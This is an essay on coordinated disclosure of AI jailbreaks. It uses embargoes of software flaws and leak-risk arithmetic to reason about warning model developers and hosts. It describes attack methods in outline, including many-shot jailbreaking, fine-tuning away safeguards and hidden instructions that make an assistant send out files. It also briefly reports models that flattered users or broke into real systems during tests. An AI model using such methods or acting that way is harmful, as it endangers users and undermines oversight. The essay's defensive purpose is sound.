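EFAIL was a set of attacks on encrypted email. An attacker could alter an encrypted message they had obtained so that the recipient's email program decrypted the text and sent it back to them. According to *a unified timeline*, compiled from public sources, the German researchers who found the attacks made their first contact with a vendor, Mozilla, on 25 October 2017. They reached others over the following months and proposed publishing in April 2018, which was later postponed to 15 May.

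The researchers wanted people to stop using the affected tools before the details came out. On 14 May they issued a public warning, and EFF (2018), a digital-rights group that had been in contact with them, confirmed the danger and announced that the full paper would follow at 07:00 UTC the next day. According to Gizmodo's *New PGP Encryption Exploits Are Being Discovered Almost Every Other Day*, Werner Koch, the principal author of the widely used encryption software GnuPG, published an explanation of how the attack worked about two hours after EFF's warning. The Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung also appears to have published that day, so it is unclear who is most to blame. By 12:19 UTC, chano79thstreet (2018), in *Email security*, had told a list of network operators that the embargo had broken and linked to the full details, almost 19 hours ahead of schedule.

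In *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME*, Koch (2018) called the Efail warning "pretty overblown". He believed that nobody had contacted the GnuPG team, but a little over an hour later he searched his old email and found an advisory that the researchers had sent on 24 November 2017, asking him to keep it confidential until they agreed a date. He had decided at the time that GnuPG wasn't at fault and had evidently forgotten the exchange. Meanwhile, he had obtained a copy of the paper prepared for a different email program, with the names of other affected products blacked out.

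EFAIL's embargo lasted 201 days and failed on the last one. A frightening warning with no explanation gave knowledgeable people a motive to correct it, and they could hardly do so without describing the flaw. *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?*, a post on a cryptography blog, argued that some criticism of the researchers was unfair. They had, after all, warned vendors for months. Their more avoidable mistake was to leave a day between the warning and the details.

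### What carries over to jailbreaks

The kind of leak that ended the Meltdown embargo early is much less likely with closed models, since their developers fix them privately. A crude classifier could still reveal an attack through its new refusals, though a narrower one would reveal less. If a company had responded to many-shot jailbreaking by rejecting every long prompt that contained an invented conversation, people with harmless prompts of that kind would have complained, and their complaints would have described the attack quite well.

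If several companies changed the same thing in the same week, that would be a stronger clue, though mostly to jailbreakers who already knew the technique. The danger is larger for developers that publish their safeguards. A company that releases a new open classifier, or the examples it used to train one, gives attackers something to study, as OpenBSD's patch did.

Jailbreaks are also easier to leak than most software flaws. Rebuilding a working Spectre attack from a rumour took specialist knowledge of how processors behave, but one sentence is enough to explain most of an attack like many-shot jailbreaking. A recipient can therefore leak a jailbreak in casual conversation without realising how much they have given away.

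For the same reason, an EFAIL-style public warning would be a mistake in most AI cases. The EFAIL warning was defensible because email users had to switch off the vulnerable tools themselves, whereas users of a closed model can leave the repair to its developer. Firms that run their own copies of a model do have to act themselves, but the finder can tell them privately.

People also take secrets with them when they change jobs. An employee who leaves a briefed laboratory to join a company outside the briefing, or to publish independently, may know about an attack that the new employer wants to fix or the new audience wants to read about. Embargo lists also tend to omit the reviewers of academic papers. Vanhoef submitted the KRACK paper for review on 19 May 2017, about eight weeks before he told the first vendor. AI researchers who send a jailbreak paper to a conference should count the reviewers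 among the people who know.

Finally, somebody else may find the attack. Horn lists ten other people who reported the processor flaws before publication, and *Meltdown* (2018), the academic paper on one of the flaws, notes in a footnote that its authors and Horn found the attack independently. Shortening the embargo reduces this risk, but warning fewer companies doesn't.

### How long the secret might last

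A simple calculation shows how the length of the list and the length of the embargo combine. Suppose each recipient has a probability p of leaking in any given week. If n companies know for w weeks, the chance that the secret survives is

(1 − p)^(n × w)

The exponent is the number of recipient-weeks, so one company that knows for eight weeks adds as much risk as eight companies that know for one. With p at 1%, an eight-week embargo among 4 recipients involves 32 recipient-weeks and has a 0.99^32, or about 72.5%, chance of holding. With 15 recipients, the chance falls to 0.99^120, or about 30%. Shortening the embargo to two weeks raises it to about 74%, slightly higher than for 4 recipients over eight weeks.

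The 1% rate is illustrative, and no one has measured the true rate for AI briefings. The table also includes a rate of 0.1%, and a staggered embargo in which 4 companies know for eight weeks and another 11 know for only the last two weeks.

| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of surviving if p = 1% | Chance of surviving if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 recipients, 2 weeks | 92% | 99% |
| 4 recipients, 8 weeks | 72.5% | 97% |
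| 15 recipients, 2 weeks | 74% | 97% |
| 15 recipients, 8 weeks | 30% | 89% |
| 4 recipients for 8 weeks, 11 more for the last 2 | 58% | 95% |

The case for staggering depends heavily on which column is closer to the truth. At 1%, staggering almost doubles the chance of keeping the secret compared with telling all 15 companies at the start. At 0.1%, it adds only six percentage points, which may not be worth leaving 11 companies unprepared if the attack comes out early.

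CERT/CC's experience suggests the lower rate for ordinary cases. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of "a few leaks" by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified. If every recipient had had a 1% chance of leaking each week, there would have been far more. But most of those cases were small, and some leaks probably went unnoticed. A universal jailbreak of every leading model would attract a lot of interest from the press and other researchers, which would make it harder to keep secret.

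Even if each company has a 1% chance of leaking per week, briefing one more company six weeks before publication adds only about a 6% chance of a leak. In the earlier example, leaving out model C's developer was justified only if its chance of leaking reached 43%, and that figure is for an immediate leak, which would do more damage than a later one.

The formula treats each leak as independent and the weekly risk as constant, and both assumptions are doubtful. A journalist who hears a rumour may call every company on the list, and staff at different companies talk to each other. If leaks cluster, embargoes hold somewhat more often than the formula predicts. The risk also seems to rise towards the end of an embargo. The processor flaws stayed secret for about five months, until developers began preparing the fixes, and EFAIL's embargo broke after the researchers announced that details were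 coming. Halving an embargo's length may therefore remove less than half the risk.

If there is a 2% chance each week that an outsider independently finds and reveals the attack, an eight-week embargo has a 15% chance of failing even if no recipient leaks it. Adding the 1% leak rate lowers the chance that the embargo holds to about 62% with 4 recipients and 25% with 15. Manion's conclusion that broader cases need shorter embargoes follows from the same arithmetic, though a shorter embargo also gives slow companies less time to build a fix.

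### The Irregular case

When several AI companies hear about the same problem, they can end up announcing it at different times. In late July 2026, Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests on AI models, told the developers concerned that their models had broken into real systems during its tests in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed their incidents over seven weeks. Google was last, and Bloomberg reported its confirmation on 18 September, so the first company must have gone public within days of hearing from Irregular.

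The case concerned test environments, not a jailbreak. OpenAI said that, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test systems had live internet access although OpenAI's models had been told they were in a simulation. This information didn't give attackers a method to try on other companies' models. There is no indication that the four had agreed to an embargo or that anyone broke one.

The sequence would matter much more with an attack. By August reporters had already traced the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents to a single supplier, and Irregular later confirmed that all four were the same issue. If three developers had instead announced, weeks apart, that they had blocked a new jailbreak, readers would have had good reason to try it on the fourth company's model. A company can therefore expose a competitor's customers by reassuring its own, even if it reveals nothing about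 the competitor. For weeks the public also saw four separate breakouts, though in Constantin's account they were substantially one problem at one supplier.

### Planning for early publication

An embargo plan should name the person who can end the embargo early and say what would justify it. Google moved its date up because of reports and speculation, which made sense because outsiders had already located the flaw. For jailbreaks, speculation is a poor trigger, since people often claim to have broken every leading model. Better triggers are a public description accurate enough for others to use, or evidence that attackers are already using the method. Recipients should have to report either one to the finder immediately, even if they suspect their own staff caused the leak.

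The finder then needs a named contact and a deputy at each company so that it can reach everyone within the hour. Anyone due to be told in the final days, such as a government or a small host, should be on the same emergency list. Otherwise, if publication comes early, they will get no warning, as happened to US-CERT.

If the finder changes the date, every recipient should confirm the new one in writing, because OpenBSD's case shows how easily people can end up working to two different dates. The plan should also say whether recipients may release fixes before publication. Developers of closed models generally should release them early, provided they don't announce what they have blocked. Fixes that involve public code, published classifiers or new open-weight models should wait for the common date. Koch's forgotten email is reason enough to send reminders every month or so during a long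 embargo. Each draft should state on its first page that the embargo covers anyone who receives a copy, even second-hand.

Recipients can prepare for a leak by building a temporary filter in the first week or two while they work on a proper fix. In a blog post critical of embargoes, Unangst notes that vulnerabilities sometimes become public without warning, so users can't count on patching to a schedule. A temporary filter will probably refuse some legitimate requests, and companies should test it before they need it. A hurried repair can go badly, as the faulty Windows update did.

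The plan should also cover what the finder will publish if the publication date moves up. Google's team released its technical report almost at once, but a jailbreak's finder can publish in two parts. If the method leaks in week 3 of the hypothetical case, when A has its fix but B needs three more weeks and C needs nine, the finder could confirm the attack in general terms, tell hosts how to screen for it, and hold back prompts and code until week 12. This works only if the leak was vague. If working prompts are already circulating, the finder gains little by withholding them and should send them immediately to every affected developer and host, starting with those that had no warning.

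## How long does a fix take, and how long should the window be?

The hypothetical finder knows that A, B and C need 2, 6 and 12 weeks only because their developers said so. A developer can usually block a known jailbreak long before it can train the weakness out of its model, and its estimate for a fix could mean either one.

### What a briefed developer can do

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. This needs no training, so a developer could write new wording in a day and then check that ordinary answers haven't got worse. Added text can work well against a known attack, as Anthropic's warnings did against many-shot jailbreaking. But a new system prompt on the developer's own site won't reach everyone who uses the model, because companies that build products on it generally write their own system prompts.

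Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared added text with four other quick remedies, including retraining a safety classifier. They used six known kinds of jailbreak, among them many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key, and gave each defence a few successful examples. An AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. With only the original examples, the added text worked better than the retrained classifier. Including the imitations cut the average success rate of attacks on the classifier from 12% to about 1.3% but barely improved the added text, so the classifier then worked better.

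The classifier screened prompts before they reached the model. After the researchers had seen one example of each attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% when the same attack was used with new requests. It cut the success rate by 93.6% for altered versions that were not in its training data, such as a coded request in a different cipher. Both figures are averages over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

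Results in practice may be worse. The researchers made the altered versions themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design around it. They suspect the classifier refused few extra harmless requests partly because its training included queries from the collection they used to measure refusals. They also assumed that a company can spot a jailbroken answer after the event, but a briefing removes that difficulty because the finder supplies the example. A finder who sends even one working prompt therefore helps the recipient much more than one who only describes the method.

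Peng and colleagues measured their fix in examples rather than days. The clearest public timing comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days of a government order prompted by a reported jailbreak. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The fix covered one narrow technique, and Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because it had withdrawn the model in the meantime.

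Making an existing classifier stricter should be faster still. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it can widen that margin. People with legitimate requests would then get more refusals until the company has a better fix.

Restricting the product is technically easy but harder to agree on inside a company, because all users lose the feature. Anthropic could have stopped many-shot jailbreaking by shortening the context window but chose not to. Restrictions suit cases where few customers need the feature the attack uses, as when OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after being warned about parameter theft.

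New safety training takes longer because it can change the model's answers on any subject, so the developer has to test far more than whether it stops the attack. The evidence on how well it works is mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery's training nearly stopped many-shot attacks on one small model. But Peng and colleagues point out that people publicly broke some of the best training-based defences within hours of their release.

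The slowest fix is to wait for the next model. This allows the deepest changes, but a developer is unlikely to move a release date for one jailbreak, and the new model may have its own weaknesses, as Grok 4.5 did.

A developer can use all of these remedies, adding text on the first day, deploying a classifier in the third week and including the attack in the next round of training. The finder should therefore ask each recipient for two dates, one for a working block and one for a lasting repair.

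### Is a quick fix a real fix?

Google and its critics, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, disagree less than they seem to about whether jailbreaks need long-term work, because they are describing different repairs. Peng and colleagues' results support the critics' claim that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks, at least for six classes that were already known. Google has a good case that the underlying weakness needs long-term work. After more safety training in 2024, many-shot jailbreaking still worked with longer prompts, and a universal attack published in 2025 still worked on OpenAI models released long after the company's 2023 warning. That history is a poor reason to turn reports away, though, because a company that expects a lasting repair to take years needs temporary blocks even more, and it can't build those without examples.

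A temporary block can fail after the flaw is published, when attackers already know where to look. In September 2014, after an embargo of about 12 days, the maintainers of Bash, a program that runs commands on most Linux and Apple computers, released a fix for a flaw known as Shellshock. Researchers found a way round the fix within a day, and the maintainers had to issue several more patches over the next two weeks.

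Readers will try variations on a jailbreak as soon as it is published, so a hurried fix may not hold. The developer should test its fix against altered versions of the attack, and the finder can help by holding back some prompts for a final check. The finder also needs a rule for fixes that turn out to be incomplete. In 2020 Google's Project Zero decided to add such failures to the original report and give the vendor no new deadline, according to Security Magazine. That discourages superficial fixes, but it suits software better than jailbreaks, where almost every fix is incomplete to some degree.

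### The published windows

Transluce's 60-day limit is the only one here that plainly covers jailbreaks. The others concern software, and several have just changed. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced new rules for Project Zero on 13 November 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has the full terms.

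The table also includes CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and the May 2025 version of Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, which gives the rules for a private mailing list that warns Linux distributors. The remaining two are OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws in third-party software, and the security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which has an unusually long window.

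| Who sets the rule | Time from warning to publication | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 60 days at most | Agreement, if the developer is making a real effort |
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Attacks under way, details already public, or the vendor's request |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier for attacks under way; later if a technical standard must change |
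| Linux distributors' list | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | No longer embargoes |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 more days for progress; 7 days in total if attacks are under way |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | Usually waits for the vendor's consent |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attacks are under way; no extensions |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each assumes something different about when a patch will exist and what happens after its release. Openwall's 14 days are meant for packaging and testing. It wants finders to approach the software's own developers first, so that a fix is ready for distributors to apply. According to a documentation change archived on Patchew, the Linux kernel's security team starts any embargo when a fix becomes available, whereas the distributors' list starts counting at the first message.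 The 14-day figure is therefore a poor guide for a jailbreak with no known fix, because it doesn't include the time needed to develop one.

CERT/CC and Project Zero publish whether or not there is a patch. CERT/CC does so because finders who see no prospect of publication tend to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. It also thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. Project Zero now disagrees about the limit. From 2021 it allowed 90 days for a fix, then 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich says Project Zero abandoned that arrangement because AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw and lets them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so extra secrecy after the patch protects hardly anyone.

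Anthropic agrees about rediscovery but still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it. This dispute mostly doesn't apply to closed models, because users have no patch to install and attackers have none to reverse-engineer.

Hosts are the exception, because they may not apply a fix until some time after the model's developer has it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described a similar delay, the "upstream patch gap" between a supplier having a fix and the companies that depend on it putting that fix into their products. To address this, Project Zero announced, about a week after each report, which vendor had received it and when the deadline would fall, without technical details. An announcement like that would alert the hosts of an affected model. But jailbreakers would also learn from it which models to concentrate on, and they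 might need little more information to work out a simple attack, so a private message to the hosts is safer.

No AI developer seems to have published a window for warning rivals about a jailbreak. The closest provision is in Anthropic's software policy, which says the company aims to inform and support every affected maintainer before publishing a flaw found across many projects. AI developers keep more control over the timing when a report concerns their own systems. OpenAI agrees a disclosure timeline with the researcher once a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place, and Anthropic asks researchers in its bug bounty programme to wait for written confirmation before publishing. Neither rule sets a deadline for the company.

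### What a week of secrecy is worth

Suppose that each week of secrecy costs 1.5 units. That figure combines the risk that somebody leaks or rediscovers the attack with the harm of keeping customers and outside researchers uninformed. After publication, each developer without a fix costs 1 unit a week. If the finder publishes in week w, the total for A, B and C is

1.5w + max(0, 2 − w) + max(0, 6 − w) + max(0, 12 − w)

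Each "max" term is the number of weeks for which one developer remains exposed, or zero if it has finished.

| Publish in week | Cost of secrecy | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Exposure of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The best time to publish is week 6. Each further week of waiting adds 1.5 units of harm and prevents 1 unit for every developer still working on a fix. Until week 6, at least two developers are still working on one, so waiting prevents more harm than it adds. After that, only C is, so the finder should publish even though C is still exposed. The calculation omits model D, whose downloaded copies would never count as fixed.

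The cost stays fairly flat around the best date. Publishing after 30 days (Anthropic's shorter window), 45 days (CERT/CC's) or 60 days (Transluce's) would cost 15.9, 15.2 or 16.3 units respectively, so on these figures the choice among them hardly matters. Project Zero's current 90 days would cost 19.3, nearly as much as publishing immediately.

The best date itself depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

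| Changed assumption | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 6 | Week 12 | Best week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy costs 0.5 a week | 20 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Secrecy costs 2.5 a week | 20 | 19 | 21 | 30 | 2 |
| Secrecy costs 3.5 a week | 20 | 21 | 27 | 42 | 0 |
| C's exposure counts double | 32 | 27 | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| Attackers switch to any unfixed model | 36 | 33 | 27 | 18 | 12 |
| B and C have a 90% effective filter by week 3 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 18 | 3 (cost 5.7) |

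Keeping an attack secret becomes riskier as more people know about it and as rediscovery becomes more likely, so a long list of recipients favours an earlier publication date. The risk probably also rises over time, because embargoes tend to fail near the end, which is another reason not to wait for the slowest company.

The row on attackers who switch models matters most for weapons instructions, which a determined person can seek from any capable model. In that row, total harm is assumed to stay at 3 units a week as long as any one model remains unfixed. Fixing A and B alone then achieves nothing, so the finder should wait for C. If the harm were only 1 unit a week, the same reasoning would favour publishing at once. A compromise date such as week 6 is not best in either case. It makes sense only if protecting some developers' users has value while others remain exposed.

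The last row changes the result most. If B and C can each deploy a filter by week 3 that stops 90% of the harm while they work on a lasting repair, the best date moves to week 3 and the cost falls from 15 to 5.7. Anthropic's 18 days suggests that three weeks is possible, and Peng and colleagues' tests suggest that 90% is, though neither shows that a smaller company could do the same. The finder has more influence over this than over anything else in the table, because it can send working examples on the first day and share any filter or training data it has built.

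### A fixed date or a moving one

These calculations treat the fix times as given, but a deadline can change them. If a firm date in week 6 leads C's developer to finish in 8 weeks, the cost falls from 15 units to 11. If the finder promises to wait until everyone is ready, C's developer has little reason to hurry or to give an honest estimate.

Project Zero chose a fixed date partly for practical reasons. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich says negotiating with vendors over whether each one is fixed is becoming unmanageable. That problem doesn't arise for someone briefing five developers about a single jailbreak.

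Two of the software vendors' objections also apply to AI developers. Staff may work on whichever flaw has a deadline and neglect a worse one, and a company that can't meet the deadline may stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the window in stages. Someone who finds an attack could instead set the deadline for a temporary filter, which even C's developer should be able to build in time.

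Shorter deadlines also depend on somebody being free to do the work. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. When Project Zero revised its policy for 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws in its reports within 90 days. The figures aren't directly comparable, since many of Anthropic's reports may be recent and volunteers maintain many of the projects. But they may help explain why the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Large AI companies have paid safety staff and receive few reports of this kind, but a small developer with one engineer on safeguards is closer to the volunteers' position.

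Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, presumably because it expects them to fix those first. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, not whether attackers will find it. The cost model partly supports her. A jailbreak that is twice as dangerous does twice as much harm through each developer still exposed after publication, but it also does twice as much harm if an attacker finds it during the embargo. If that risk accounts for most of the harm from secrecy, both sides double and week 6 remains best. If the harm from secrecy comes mainly from keeping customers and researchers uninformed, it doesn't double, and a more dangerous jailbreak justifies a longer wait.

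Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks raises the grade when no near-term fix exists. A rule that gave less time for higher grades would therefore give developers less time for jailbreaks that take longer to fix. Publishing a jailbreak would also raise its grade, because the grade depends partly on how easily attackers can obtain the method.

Progress is a better reason to move a date, provided the finder can check it. Project Zero struggles most with code it can't inspect, and outside finders can't inspect a closed model's safeguards either. But they can rerun the attack and count how often it succeeds. The finder and developer would need to agree at the start on what counts as fixed, for example fewer than 2 successes in 40 requests across prompts the developer hasn't seen, with no large rise in refusals of harmless requests.

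For a jailbreak that affects only closed models, a reasonable default would be to publish after 45 days, with one 14-day extension for a developer that already has a filter running and can show what remains to be done. Waiting that long adds little harm and gives even slow companies a deadline they can meet. A developer that has done nothing by day 45 should not get the extension, because there is no reason to expect two more weeks to help.

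There is little data to support such a default. Anthropic reports that people are rediscovering software flaws more often but gives no rate, and nobody seems to have measured how often separate groups find the same jailbreak. Figures on how long fixes take are also missing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish them for each model. A finder could then compare the 12 weeks requested for C with the time C's developer had needed before. Without waiting for that body, finders could send a warning, run the same 40 prompts against each closed model every week, note when the success rate falls, and publish those dates in the paper.

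## What use is a warning when released models cannot be patched?

A 45-day window suits closed models because their developers can use the time to fix them. Model D's developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. A warning about D may still be worth sending, but its value depends on who would use the attack and against whom.

### Why the flaw stays

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Four months later it released the parameters of gpt-oss-120b, a step it could not have undone in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, at over 3 million a month. Hugging Face could stop offering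 the model, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

People can also alter those copies. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Some of the damage is accidental. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A company that adapts D to its own work may therefore lose some of D's protection against jailbreaks without noticing. If D's developer publishes a corrected version, the company has to adapt that version again to benefit from it.

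Hosts are in a better position, since they can replace their copy of D or put a classifier in front of it for all their customers at once.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that developers have to check a model's security before release, assuming attackers will modify it. Few seem to do this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful purposes before release.

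### What an attacker gains

When the attack is a jailbreak, publishing it may add little to what people can already do with D. Someone with modest skills can strip the safeguards, and someone with none can download a stripped copy. Tse and colleagues make this point about ordinary users, who would otherwise depend on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. A stripped model is also easier to use, because a jailbreak has to be typed into every conversation.

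Open-weight models that users reach through a host are an exception. The largest ones need more computing power than most people own, so many of their users probably rely on a host. Those users can't fine-tune away the refusals or remove the host's classifier, so a jailbreak is as useful to them as it would be on a closed model. The host can also fix the jailbreak, as a closed model's developer could. Anyone who finds a jailbreak in D should therefore treat each large host as a separate closed model with its own fix time.

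Other attacks are aimed at D's users. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or document so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private files to the attacker. Being able to strip D's safeguards doesn't help here, because the attacker doesn't control the copy that reads the document. Users have good reason to install a corrected version, as website owners did after Heartbleed. D's developer and hosts can prepare that version while the attack is still secret. But nobody has a list of everyone who runs D, so a public announcement is the only way to reach most of them. Tse and colleagues also warn that a flaw in a base model can cause many products built on it to fail together.

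Attackers can also use D to develop attacks on closed models, as Zou and colleagues did with small open-weight models in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such flaws are harder to find by working on a closed model directly, because its provider monitors and controls use. The finder should set the publication date by how long the closed models' developers need to respond, since D's users may be in no danger. Attackers will still be able to build new variants with D after that date, but the closed models' developers can also use it to generate variants for training their classifiers.

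Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models as well as open-weight ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open-weight models, cites researchers who removed safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. A finder whose attack relies on fine-tuning should therefore also warn closed-model developers that offer such a service.

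### Who can act on a warning

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes patching a flaw from remediating it, which can include taking the system out of service, and from mitigating it, which means reducing the harm while the flaw remains. It adds that machine-learning engineers don't generally make these distinctions. The distinctions matter for D because people running downloaded copies can still remediate or mitigate a flaw that D's developer can no longer patch for them.

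D's developer can prepare a corrected version and include the attack in the next model's training. A warning is most valuable if it arrives before the developer releases the parameters. Z.AI, which co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave wider access through its own servers, and it published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. Before publishing them, Z.AI could have fixed a reported jailbreak for everybody. A developer can't do that once the parameters are public, so anyone who finds a flaw during a staged release should report it the same day and ask the developer to delay publishing them.

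Even if a developer can do nothing about a released model, a warning can help it protect the next one. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which proposes regulation for advanced AI, acknowledges that publishing AI-specific vulnerabilities could be harmful. It still recommends that companies commit to accepting reports, responding in good time where possible, and protecting the researchers who send them.

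Hosts can act fastest, and a finder should give them the same working examples it gives developers of closed models. Sites that distribute models for people to run elsewhere, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, have less power. They can put a warning on D's page or remove versions that break their rules, but Tse and colleagues say that restrictions on the original model don't reliably carry over to modified versions that people upload. Casper and colleagues add that platforms struggle to identify versions that break their policies.

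Researchers have also developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its parameters, and used them to reconstruct family trees of open-weight models. A finder or distribution site could use such a tree to locate popular models built on D, including those that don't mention D in their name, and warn their makers. These makers are easy to miss because they are neither D's developer nor its hosts.

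Businesses that run their own copy can mitigate an attack on their users without a new model. If hidden instructions in a document can make D send files, a business can stop D from sending anything while D reads outside documents. A useful warning specifies which feature to restrict and how to test the result, including after the business fine-tunes the model. Most businesses will get this advice only when it becomes public, but a host or supplier could pass it to its largest customers a few days earlier.

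### Safeguards meant to resist removal

D's permanence would matter less if developers could build safeguards that users can't remove. Researchers have tried for several years, with poor results so far. One approach, unlearning, is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, says that people can reverse it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

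Defences also tend to look stronger when their inventors test them than when others do. Casper and colleagues find that papers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues also question whether a longer delay would matter much, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

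Until recently, filtering the training data looked like the best alternative. A model that was never trained on a dangerous subject has no knowledge of it for an attacker to extract. O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, led a 2025 study in which filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological threats far better than models that had received safety training afterwards. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. But the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a relevant textbook or paper, and OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits such as refusing harmful requests, so it would reduce what a jailbreak can extract without preventing the jailbreak.

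In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues called even that result into question in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They re-examined O'Brien's models and found that a change that was easy to make, and that left the models' answers as they were, could erase the filtered model's measured advantage. They conclude that this kind of filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering. Their evidence is from one pair of models, with three runs of each attack and a short training budget. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one, at 54% against 60%. The study is a good reason not to rely on filtering, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless. Nothing available in late 2026 justifies a finder in assuming that D's safeguards will hold.

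### How far open models are behind

The gap between open and closed models affects how much harm a permanent flaw can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, based on an index that combines many tests.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills are similar or somewhat longer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An October entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two used different tests and models, so the higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap has widened. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards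 and testing, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The true gap may be larger. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An understatement is plausible because developers can train towards public tests, but the post describes its own data as imperfect.

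Even an eight-month gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long secrecy is useful. If a closed model can now give serious help with an attack, an open-weight model will probably be able to do so within a year, and users will be able to strip its safeguards. After that, keeping a jailbreak of the closed model secret protects much less, because people can get the same help from the open-weight model.

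### Adding D to the cost model

The earlier model assigned a penalty of 1.5 units to each week of secrecy and 1 unit to each week that a developer was exposed after publication. With only A, B and C, week 6 was the best time to publish. Suppose people keep using D for 52 weeks, and each of those weeks after publication also adds 1 unit. This adds max(0, 52 − w) to the formula, where w is the publication week.

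The best publication date moves to week 12. Between weeks 6 and 12, C and D are both vulnerable, so each week of waiting adds 1.5 units of harm and prevents 2. After week 12 only D is still vulnerable, and each week of waiting prevents just 1. Total harm is 61 units for publication in week 6 and 58 for week 12.

If there are two models like D, each week of waiting prevents at least 2 units until week 52. Waiting the whole year then gives the lowest total, 78 units compared with 98 for publishing in week 12. In practice that comes close to never publishing, because by week 52 people will be using newer open-weight models. Unless the briefing has changed how developers train them, some will have the same flaw and the count will start again.

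| Open-weight models included | Week 0 | Week 6 | Week 12 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 18 | 78 |
| One, exposed for 52 weeks | 72 | 61 | 58 | 78 |
| Two, exposed for 52 weeks | 124 | 107 | 98 | 78 |
| Two, each week of exposure counted as 0.2 | 40.8 | 33.4 | 34 | 78 |
| Two, with 80% of their use protected from week 12 | 60 | 43 | 34 | 78 |

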